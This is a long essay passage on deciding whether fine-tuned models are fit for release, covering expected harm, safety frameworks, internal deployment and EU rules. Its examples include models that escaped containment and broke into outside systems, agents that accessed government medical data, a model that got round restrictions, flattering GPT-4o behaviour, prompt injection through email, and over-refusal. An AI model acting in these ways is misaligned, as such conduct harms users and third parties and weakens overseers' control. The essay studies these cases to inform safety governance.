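A: 36,000 − 300s

B: 20,000 − 50s

C: 50s − 12,000

A is best if a successful attack does less than $64 of harm on average, B is best between $64 and $320, and C is best above $320. These thresholds match the weights of 1.6 and 8 in the weighted score, because one task point is worth $4,000 a month and one point of attack success means 100 more successful attacks. Expected benefit minus expected harm is therefore also a weighted score, but its weights come from estimates that people can check and dispute.

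The same calculation gives a tolerance:

tolerance = acceptable extra harm / (attempts × harm per success)

If the company is willing to accept $5,000 of extra harm a month from 10,000 attempts, the tolerances are as follows.

| Harm per success | Tolerance | Extra successes a month |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 10 points | 1,000 |
| $50 | 1 point | 100 |
| $5,000 | 0.01 points | 1 |

A tolerance of one point therefore makes sense only for fairly mild harm. In the severe case, no practical test could detect a rise of 0.01 points, so the company also has to restrict what a successful attack can reach.

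### Problems with estimating harm

The number of attempts and the success rate have to describe the same attacks. They may not if the number of attempts comes from customer records and the success rate from a published test set. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) compared harmful prompts from two collections of real conversations with those in four standard test sets. They rated how much money, skill and equipment a person would need to carry out each request. The test-set requests scored about 1.5 times as high on average, so the test sets contained too many difficult requests and too few easy ones compared with real use.

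They define expected harm as severity multiplied by the probability that someone carries out the act after getting the answer. The definition is sensible, but their severity scale runs only from 1 to 5, so a team that multiplied by those numbers would count a catastrophe as only five times as bad as the mildest harm.

The number of attempts can also change. If attackers hear that the new model is easier to fool and increase their attempts from 10,000 to 15,000 a month, their successes against A will rise from 600 to 900.

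For a general assistant that might help someone cause large-scale harm, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a fuller version of the formula:

expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the chance of succeeding after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are prepared to try. Safeguards reduce the harm by making each useful answer take longer to get. The developer calculates the total harm with and without the assistant, and does not deploy it if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. At a promotion gate, the developer could also subtract the incumbent's total from the candidate's to find how much harm the candidate adds.

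The inputs are hard to estimate. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They warn that very cautious estimates may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts to estimate how a model's benchmark scores affect each risk factor, then uses simulation to carry their uncertainty into the estimate of total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives results for nine risk models of cyberattacks, but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing limits on misuse on expected harm, but found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons.

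Estimates of expected harm are most reliable for frequent, fairly cheap failures, such as unauthorized refunds, because a company has records of them. They are least reliable for rare, severe failures, where a wrong estimate would matter most.

### When the average improves but harm increases

The overall attack success rate can fall while expected harm rises. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 monthly attempts would each do $5 of harm if they succeeded, and the other 100, which target personal data, would each do $5,000.

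| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, mild attacks | 3% | 2.5% |
| Success rate, attacks on personal data | 1% | 5% |
| Overall success rate | 2.98% | 2.53% |
| Expected harm a month | $6,485 | about $26,200 |

The candidate looks safer overall but does four times as much harm. The team would miss this under any of the five rules if it considered only the overall rate.

*Beyond Average Safety* includes a short proof that a limit on the average worsening can still allow some prompts to become unacceptably worse. If the average worsening may be at most μ, and a worsening above τ is unacceptable, then almost μ/τ of the prompts can be unacceptably worse. This happens when that share of prompts worsens by slightly more than τ and the rest don't change. With μ at 0.1 and τ at 1, for example, nearly one prompt in ten could be unacceptably worse.

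The paper's alternative is to limit the share of prompts that worsen too much. In its main experiments, the target was to let the probability of the safe answer fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the safety examples. This is better than limiting the average, but it treats all prompts alike. The permitted 5% could include every prompt about personal data, so severe categories need their own limits.

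Another option is to average only the worst cases. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored 11 models on 901 prompts about bias and other social harms, and calculated each model's average over its worst 5% of prompts. They propose excluding every model for which this average exceeds a set tolerance. They argue that ordinary averages conceal large differences in the worst cases, but their results only weakly support this. Ranking the models by ordinary average would have swapped only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An ordinary average may be a reasonable guide when severe failures are spread over many prompts, but it can mislead badly when they are concentrated in a small category.

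### When a capability gain raises the danger

A successful attack on a more capable model may do more harm. If B's extra skill makes each successful attack 50% more harmful, its expected harm is 75% higher than the incumbent's (3.5 / 3 × 1.5 = 1.75), even though its attack success rate is only half a percentage point higher.

A capability gain makes a successful attack more harmful when the new skill is part of the harmful act. If the candidate model has become better at finding customer records, an attacker who gets past its refusals will also find them more easily. An improvement in explaining delivery times probably wouldn't make a successful attack any worse. Permissions also limit the harm, since a model that can only issue refunds of up to $20 can't issue one for $500, however skilled it becomes.

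A strong model may keep most of its capability when jailbroken, so developers can't assume that an attack will make its answers much worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced performance on five science benchmarks by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes both models, and tested only Claude models.

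It is less clear whether more capable models produce more severe harmful content in general. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected over 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models. More capable models covered a wider range of harmful material (correlation 0.55), but the correlation between capability and severity was only 0.35, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 15% of the time. The paper's summary nevertheless says that harmfulness grows with capability. The study compared different companies' models, so it doesn't show what happens when a company fine-tunes one model.

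The support team can check this for its own models by comparing the severity labels on successful attacks against each model. If successful attacks on A are also more severe than those on the incumbent, a tolerance based on the incumbent's harm per successful attack is too high.

### Hard limits or trade-offs

Supporters of hard limits distrust weights because the people who choose them often favor a particular release. A beats B if the support team sets w at 1.5, but B beats A if the team sets it at 2, and few outsiders could say which weight is right. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a limit on estimated risk has a similar weakness, because it may give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

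A supporter of trade-offs can fairly reply that limits are adjustable too. Raising the limit on attack success from one point to three changes the winner from B to A. Most of the protection comes from fixing the numbers before anyone sees the results, which a team can also do with weights. Limits still have an advantage, because a breach is much easier to spot than a bad weight inside a total.

The argument about who suffers the harm is stronger. When an attacker gets a forbidden refund, the company bears the loss but also receives most of the benefit from the better model, so it can reasonably trade one for the other. A customer whose address leaks gets nothing from the 8,000 extra requests that A resolves each month. Adding up harms and benefits treats her loss as offset by other people's gains, although nobody has compensated her.

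But refusals also harm people who had no say in the decision. A customer whose account has been stolen may urgently need help to lock it, and a wrong refusal could harm her more than a leaked address would. C would wrongly refuse 5,000 more requests a month than the incumbent to prevent 50 successful attacks. Supporters of hard limits can accept this and limit wrong refusals as well. Deciding how many to tolerate is still a trade-off, though the team makes it once and in advance.

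Reducing over-refusal can weaken safety. Khan and colleagues found that instructions meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests also acted as permission for harmful ones. They developed the instructions on one model, then tested them on GPT-5.3-Codex, which had refused none of the harmless requests without them. With the instructions, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. The test had only 150 items, so this increase could have been due to chance, but it suggests that any reduction in over-refusal needs a separate check for new harm.

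Supporters of trade-offs also object that a rule against any regression would block nearly every update, including good ones. This is a reason to allow a small tolerance, but it doesn't show that a large capability gain should make a large safety loss acceptable.

Some capability gains improve safety. A support model that gets better at checking who is asking may prevent fraud, and a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that a model could make society resilient enough for its release to be safe on balance, even if some people misuse it. A strict limit on attack success would not count these benefits. Supporters of limits can reasonably ask for evidence, because a higher task score doesn't show that a model prevents harm. If the support team believes that model A stops fraud, it should measure how much and count that as a safety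 result.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. That is sensible where the risk estimates are poor, but it leaves room for the pressure that hard limits are meant to resist. It seems better to choose between hard limits and trade-offs according to the harm. Hard limits suit harm that is severe, hard to reverse or hard to estimate, especially when it falls on people who don't share the gain. If the harm is frequent but mild, and the company can measure and pay for it, the company can weigh it against the gain.

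The support company could set a hard limit on exposures of personal data and assign a dollar cost to every other harm. The choice between A and B would then depend on what happens in the 300 extra attacks that succeed against A. If they all produce rude poems and small refunds that cost $20 on average, A's net benefit is $30,000 a month and B's is $19,000, so the company should promote A. If they include more exposures of personal data than the limit allows, A fails despite its task score of 78. The company has to separate the two kinds of harm before it tests the candidates.

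## Why a sound experiment can produce a model that should not be released

Suppose the support team repeats its training five times with different random seeds. Each time, the task score rises by seven to nine points on tickets not used in training. Five control runs, with the same amount of extra training on old transcripts, gain almost nothing. The team can claim with some confidence that the new transcripts make the model better at support. But all five models have an attack success rate of about 6%, and the company accepts a rise of at most one point over the incumbent's 3%. The claim about the transcripts still holds, but none of the five models can replace the incumbent.

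### Validity and fitness for release

An experiment is scientifically valid if its evidence supports its claim, such as that a training method raised the task score. The resulting model is fit for release only if that particular set of weights is acceptable given the users, tools and attackers it will be exposed to.

| | Scientific validity | Fitness for release |
|---|---|---|
| What the team judges | A claim, usually about a method | One checkpoint, with its tools and external safeguards |
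| What it compares | Training with and without the new ingredient | The candidate and the incumbent, plus any hard limits |
| What it needs | Several training runs, fresh test items, results from every run | Task score, attack success, severity and over-refusal for the exact weights, by slice |
| What can change the answer | A flaw in the experiment | A flaw in the tests, or a new tool, user group or attack |

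A method can work well on average even if the checkpoint the team picked is unfit for release. A model can also be useful and safe for reasons its developers have misunderstood.

Deciding whether a model is fit for release still requires sound measurement. If the team's attack test was flawed, the team can't show that the candidate is safe enough, however good the model is. But the team doesn't have to be right about why the candidate improved.

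In April 2025, OpenAI confused the question of whether an experiment's result is correct with the question of whether to release the model. Its A/B tests indicated that users liked an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and that may well have been correct. But the update also flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI had no release test for this. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update four days later, and has since said that it will block a launch over such behaviour even when A/B results look good.

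### The four combinations

Suppose the support company runs four projects, each with enough hostile prompts to settle whether the candidate is within the one-point tolerance.

| | The candidate passes the gate | The candidate fails the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **The research claim holds** | A lower learning rate reduces the safety loss. The candidate scores 75, with attack success of 3.5%. | New transcripts raise the task score. The candidate scores 78, with attack success of 6%. |
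| **The research claim fails** | Restating the customer's problem before answering was supposed to raise the score, but control runs without it did just as well. The candidate scores 74, with attack success of 3%. | The candidate scores 85, but a third of the test tickets were in its training data. Attack success is 7%. |

The company gets a better model and a reusable lesson from the learning-rate project, but only a lesson from the transcript project. That lesson is still useful because the team can now look for a way to get the same gain with less damage.

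In the restating project, the company can release the candidate because customers benefit from better answers whatever produced them. The team must still report that restating the problem made no difference. Otherwise, whoever runs the next project will probably have the model restate problems too, and pay for longer answers that are no better.

The last project has neither a reliable task score nor an acceptable model. The leak affects only the task score, because the hostile prompts were not in the training data. The team could score the model again on new tickets and might find a real improvement, but the attack success rate would still be 7%.

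### Models made unsafe on purpose

Some experiments can succeed only by producing a model that nobody should release. Betley and colleagues had to train models on insecure code to discover emergent misalignment. Evaluators also often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's guardrails, because refusals can hide what the model can do.

OpenAI made variants of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it or add protections later. Tests on the released version therefore show only how it behaves before an attacker changes it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could make the larger model.

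OpenAI produced one variant of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and others that were as capable as it could make them in biology or cybersecurity. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also wanted to find out whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

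The variant without refusals kept its general abilities, so the refusals would not stop a determined attacker. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The researchers compared the biology variant with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The variant scored one point higher on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three. The two averaged about the same on outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio. Cybersecurity scores barely moved, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 there. Another open model already came close to the variant's score on most of the biology tests.

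OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability, even after this training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the ordinary gpt-oss, but it kept the variants inside the company. If the worst version an attacker could make is still below the limit, the release doesn't depend on the refusals surviving. This reasoning holds only if the researchers tried as hard as a real attacker would. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

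METR (2025), an outside non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the study's method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It made 17 recommendations and found that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check much of the experiment, but not how OpenAI got from the scores to its decision. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report.

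### Recording a failed gate as a result

A team runs a gate to find out whether a candidate's losses are acceptable, and finding that they are not is a valid result. For the support candidate, the team might record that the new transcripts raised the task score by eight points but lowered the score under attack by three, mostly on refund requests. A later team could use this record to avoid repeating the run or to look for the same weakness in its own data.

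Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the exact model, the gate, the sample sizes and the failure. The sample sizes matter because a candidate can fail for lack of evidence, as their own ten candidates did. A record that said only "failed" would lead readers to think the training had done harm.

Failed attempts to make a model more dangerous can also support releasing it. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of raising the model's cybersecurity performance and reported that none added more than four percentage points. If they had reported only their best result, readers would have less reason to believe the model was hard to make dangerous.

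The researchers also reported a safety measure that showed no clear effect. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, so the researchers expected it to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut, but it did about as well. Because the two models differ in other ways, this is weak evidence that the cut achieved nothing, but it is still a reason for other developers not to rely on the cut alone. OpenAI released gpt-oss anyway because the case for release rested on the model's measured abilities.

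Researchers who think only promoted models count towards their reputation or pay have a reason not to report failures. Suppose a team tries a method ten times. Three candidates pass, with an average attack success rate of 3.3%, and seven fail, with an average of 5.8%. If the team reports only the three that passed, another group will expect a rate of about 3.3% from a method that averages about 5%.

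Researchers who need a model to pass the gate also have a reason to train against the kinds of prompts they know it uses, or to keep submitting candidates until one passes by luck. A reviewer who sees only the last candidate can't tell whether they did either. With a complete record, the reviewer can see how many attempts came before it and ask for a stricter test or new prompts.

Developers may also loosen the limits so that a model passes. When a promising candidate exceeds a one-point tolerance by half a point, somebody can usually find a plausible reason why the tolerance should have been two points. METR would prefer that developers publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. It recognises that new benchmarks make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers share any change with the public or outside reviewers before running the affected tests.

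It is hard to tell how often any of this happens in AI companies, because outsiders rarely learn about the candidates that failed.

### Internal use as a form of release

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back from the public in 2026, but a company's staff may still be using a model it holds back. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this internal deployment, and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public or commercial release. It also said that governance of internal deployment for highly advanced systems appeared to be absent.

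Internal use involves fewer people, but they often give the model more power. Suppose support staff adopt candidate A as an office assistant after it fails the public gate. The staff don't attack it, but it reads incoming email, and 50 messages a month contain hidden instructions. The assistant can open any customer's record, so each successful attack does $5,000 of harm on average. At a success rate of 6%, the expected harm is

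50 × 0.06 × $5,000 = $15,000 a month

If each successful attack on the public version caused only $20 of harm, 10,000 attempts a month would cause $12,000 of harm. The internal version would cause more harm with a tiny fraction of the attacks.

The access in this example is realistic. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety policy, says that employees can connect internal models to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* adds that a malicious employee or an outside thief could misuse research variants without guardrails.

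A plan to contain a model is not enough either. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were running without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had planned to keep them in an isolated test area, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Internal use therefore needs its own review, with tests that match the tools and data employees will give the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a process in which models move from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and each move requires a safety review. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with High capability need adequate safeguards before deployment,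 and those at the higher "Critical" level also need them during development.

Many researchers would object that they can't make models safer without access to unreleased ones. OpenAI's staff could not have done the gpt-oss study if the company had let them run only models fit for the public. Outside assessors need access too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four of them, including METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms, which allow assessors to receive model checkpoints, training data and source code.

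Internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Employees saw it get round restrictions in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

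Strict internal rules are also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security at OpenAI caused significant costs and delays to research, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to secured systems, which suggests that some safety research also had to wait.

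These are good reasons to let researchers use models that the public can't, but they don't justify doing so without a gate. OpenAI says it found its model's faults because internal use was limited and monitored. An internal gate can accept a much less safe model than the public gate if it also restricts who uses the model, what the model can access and how long the permission lasts.

The support company could let researchers run candidate A on invented customer records with no network connection. It might also let staff use A to draft replies, with A reading one ticket at a time and a person sending each reply. Before giving A access to the whole customer database, the company would need to test it separately with hostile emails. A would probably fail that test because its expected harm is $15,000 a month.

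## Who makes the decision and which rules bind them

The support company can decide how much risk it will accept, but if it rents its model, the vendor decides whether a fine-tuned version may run. The largest developers have published rules for their own releases, and EU law gives some of them further duties.

### Automated gates on fine-tuning platforms

A company that fine-tunes a model on a vendor's platform usually doesn't hold the weights. The vendor runs the training and can refuse to serve the resulting model. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks on customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

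Before training, Microsoft's software searches the customer's data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails and the customer receives a message listing the categories. After training, the software holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and receives a message listing the categories and suggesting a review of the training data. Microsoft doesn't charge for a run that fails either check.

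The second check is necessary because a data screen would probably pass examples that contain nothing harmful but still weaken the model's refusals, such as Qi and colleagues' ten obedience examples.

Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. The service keeps only the verdict on whether a model can be deployed, so a customer might learn that its model failed on violence, but not whether it failed narrowly or on which prompts.

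OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company tests every fine-tuned model. Its fine-tuning guide lists 13 categories, including hate, sensitive data, advice on illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. Each category has a preset threshold, and if too many test cases fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories were responsible. The customer can use these results to choose new training examples. OpenAI is winding down its platform, but existing customers can still train models for a limited time. Microsoft is expanding its own service. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced wider but still restricted access to reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5.

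The support candidate could pass in all 13 categories despite its doubled attack success rate, because the limits are fixed and granting a forbidden refund doesn't clearly belong to any category. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests for their particular use. The vendor's approval therefore only allows the company to deploy the candidate, and the company still has to decide whether to replace the incumbent.

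A vendor can also change the safety tests a fine-tuned model must pass without warning. In October 2025, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, that a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned on data analysis questions and plans for answering them had failed the safety tests. The developer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from recurring, and that the developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

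The reply suggests a fault on OpenAI's side but doesn't explain what had changed. Chance might also have contributed, since training twice with the same settings doesn't always produce identical weights. The customer can't tell whether the model has become worse or the test stricter. The vendor could make this clear by numbering each version of the gate and rerunning some previously approved models whenever it changes. The customer can also run its own tests on both the current model and the candidate every time.

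Screening of training data can be just as puzzling. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another user reported that OpenAI had rejected a file for its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted the same file for GPT-3.5. The user had checked every entry with OpenAI's public moderation model, at a very sensitive setting, and found nothing. According to the error message, either too many examples broke OpenAI's policies or the file was an attempt to make the model produce outputs that did. Nobody has independently checked either forum report. If the second report is accurate, customers can't rely on the public moderation tool to predict whether a file will pass.

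### How frontier developers treat variants

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, release many variants of each model. Testing each one fully for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive, so their safety frameworks specify when a variant needs a new assessment. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophic harms, such as those from biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so they would not cover refunds the support model is forbidden to give.

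OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. It covers new frontier models and incremental updates that raise capability more than expected. It also covers changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. If those reports still apply, OpenAI can rely on them for the variant.

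OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model, and a committee of the board oversees the process, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Two kinds of report inform the decision, one on the model's dangerous capabilities and one on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation before the leaders decide.

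OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under any rule that bases the amount of checking on expected capability, a model that is stronger than its developer realises gets too little checking.

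The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of the company's public models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a separate section for models other than Mythos 5 and a model labelled Model 2.

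Anthropic's earlier policy, from 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. The newer policy depends more on the company's judgement, although the regular reports should still pick up a series of small changes eventually.

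Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and the release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers' models.

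Anthropic's policy would not always stop the release of a model that fails its safety standards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place, while the current version commits it to delays only in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model.

Google DeepMind similarly assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, under the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). It also assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an internal governance body must accept the written case for its safety before general release.

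All three frameworks focus more on gains in capability than on losses in resistance to attack. Suppose a fine-tuned variant is no more capable in biology than the current model, but attackers get dangerous biological advice from it once in 100 attempts instead of once in 1,000. Under its framework, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its old safeguards report no longer applied. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures, but it can generally disclose them in the next one, perhaps months after release.

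Repeating the attack tests after every change to the weights would be safer, even when the variant is no more capable. These tests take much less work than a full study of dangerous abilities, and a developer could still reuse the current model's results from knowledge tests.

### EU rules on modified models

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

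The European Commission explained how this applies to fine-tuning in guidelines published in July 2025. If the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as part of the same model's life cycle, and the provider's existing duties continue. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer a rough test:

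compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The support company would be nowhere near this limit. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

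Suppose a company's vendor trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The company then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each, going through them three times, which takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The company would need to use roughly 670,000 times as much compute to pass one third of the vendor's training compute.

Compute is easy to check but is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost, since fine-tuning on a handful of examples can undo most refusals. The EU test would therefore exempt from these duties nearly every company that damages a model's safety by fine-tuning, though it spares small companies a lot of paperwork. A company that does become a provider has duties only for its own modification, so it could add to the original documentation instead of redoing it.

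The Act's separate rules on high-risk systems can also affect a modified model. Once those rules apply, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns a general-purpose system into one, takes on the provider's duties. A support model that answers questions about deliveries would not normally be high-risk, but it could become high-risk if the company started using it to assess people's creditworthiness.

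The developers of the most capable models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The Code's safety chapter requires developers who have signed it to update their report on a model if further training materially changes the model's capabilities or behaviour. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

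The chapter also has a shortcut for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, normally one whose risks the developer has fully assessed and found acceptable. For each systemic risk, the developer must be able to show that:

- it doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences;
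- no known difference in the models' design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the new model for that risk. A new model that has become easier to attack could meet the first two conditions, since neither directly measures resistance to attack. It should fail the third if the weakness increases a systemic risk and the developer knows about it, so a developer that wants to use the shortcut needs to run attack tests on the new model first. The Code doesn't require a non-inferiority test.

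California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. They don't need the state's permission to release it.

### The argument over outside decision-makers

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its test results, some critics agreed with the decision but objected to OpenAI making it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Transformer, 2026), Jackson argues that governments should assess such models and decide whether companies may release them. Companies earn money by having the best model, and he notes that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic after the delay. A competitor that is behind may give in to that pressure even if OpenAI resists it.

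Jackson also argues that OpenAI's record gives outsiders little reason to trust it. The company has repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He mentions signs that investors react badly to safety concerns, which could make a company more careful but could also make it less willing to disclose what it has found.

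One argument for letting developers decide is that they know the model well. They have the training data, the earlier checkpoints and the results of failed experiments, and they can often tell whether a strange test result comes from the model or from a broken test. An outside agency would need much of the same information and enough skilled people to interpret it.

Developers can also act faster than outside decision-makers. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against a repaired support model and 3% of the time against the current one. With 10,000 attempts a month, waiting a month for an outside decision would allow about 200 more successful attacks.

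Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, emphasises the developer's role in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A model's safety depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it, tests its safeguards and looks for problems inside it. But he also says that developers may have to be required to hold a model back, and he proposes principles for legislation.

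Anthropic's policy comes closer to Jackson's position. It says that ideally, third parties would probably judge whether every frontier developer's case for safety is adequate. Until then, Anthropic won't commit to following its strictest recommendations on its own, because developers with the weakest protections might then set the pace of AI development. Critics can reply that this worry gives Anthropic a strong reason to want a common rule soon. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a company should do before outsiders have authority than about whether outsiders should have it.

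For now, outside reviewers mostly comment on decisions. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the public version of a Risk Report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. But they receive the report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. They then have about 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

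A developer can also change its own standard. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met.

Much of the disagreement about speed would disappear if the rules treated withdrawing a model differently from releasing one. A developer should be able to withdraw a model or restore the previous one immediately, without permission. It could need outside approval only to release a model that might cause catastrophic harm to people who have no say in the decision. Requiring government approval for every update to a customer support model would be excessive, since the company bears the cost of most refunds the model gives against policy, and existing privacy law already protects customers' data.

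### Separating the roles inside a company

Even without outside approval, a company can avoid letting the people who trained a candidate decide whether it passes. The support company could divide the work as follows:

| Role | Responsibility | What the role should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Builds the candidate and proposes it for promotion | See the held-out hostile prompts or choose the tolerance |
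| Test team | Runs both models and reports every result | Depend on the training team's manager for pay or promotion |
| Approver | Applies the agreed rule and signs the decision | Have a bonus that depends on the launch date |
| Reviewer | Checks past decisions and exceptions | Review decisions that they approved |

A small company may not have enough people for this, but it can still ask someone responsible for privacy or fraud to approve the release. The head of support can give a useful opinion on the eight-point gain, but also has the strongest reason to overlook the three-point loss.

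The EU's Code calls for a similar division of responsibility at a larger scale. Signatories assign separate responsibility for managing systemic risks, supporting and monitoring that work, checking it independently, and overseeing it at board level.

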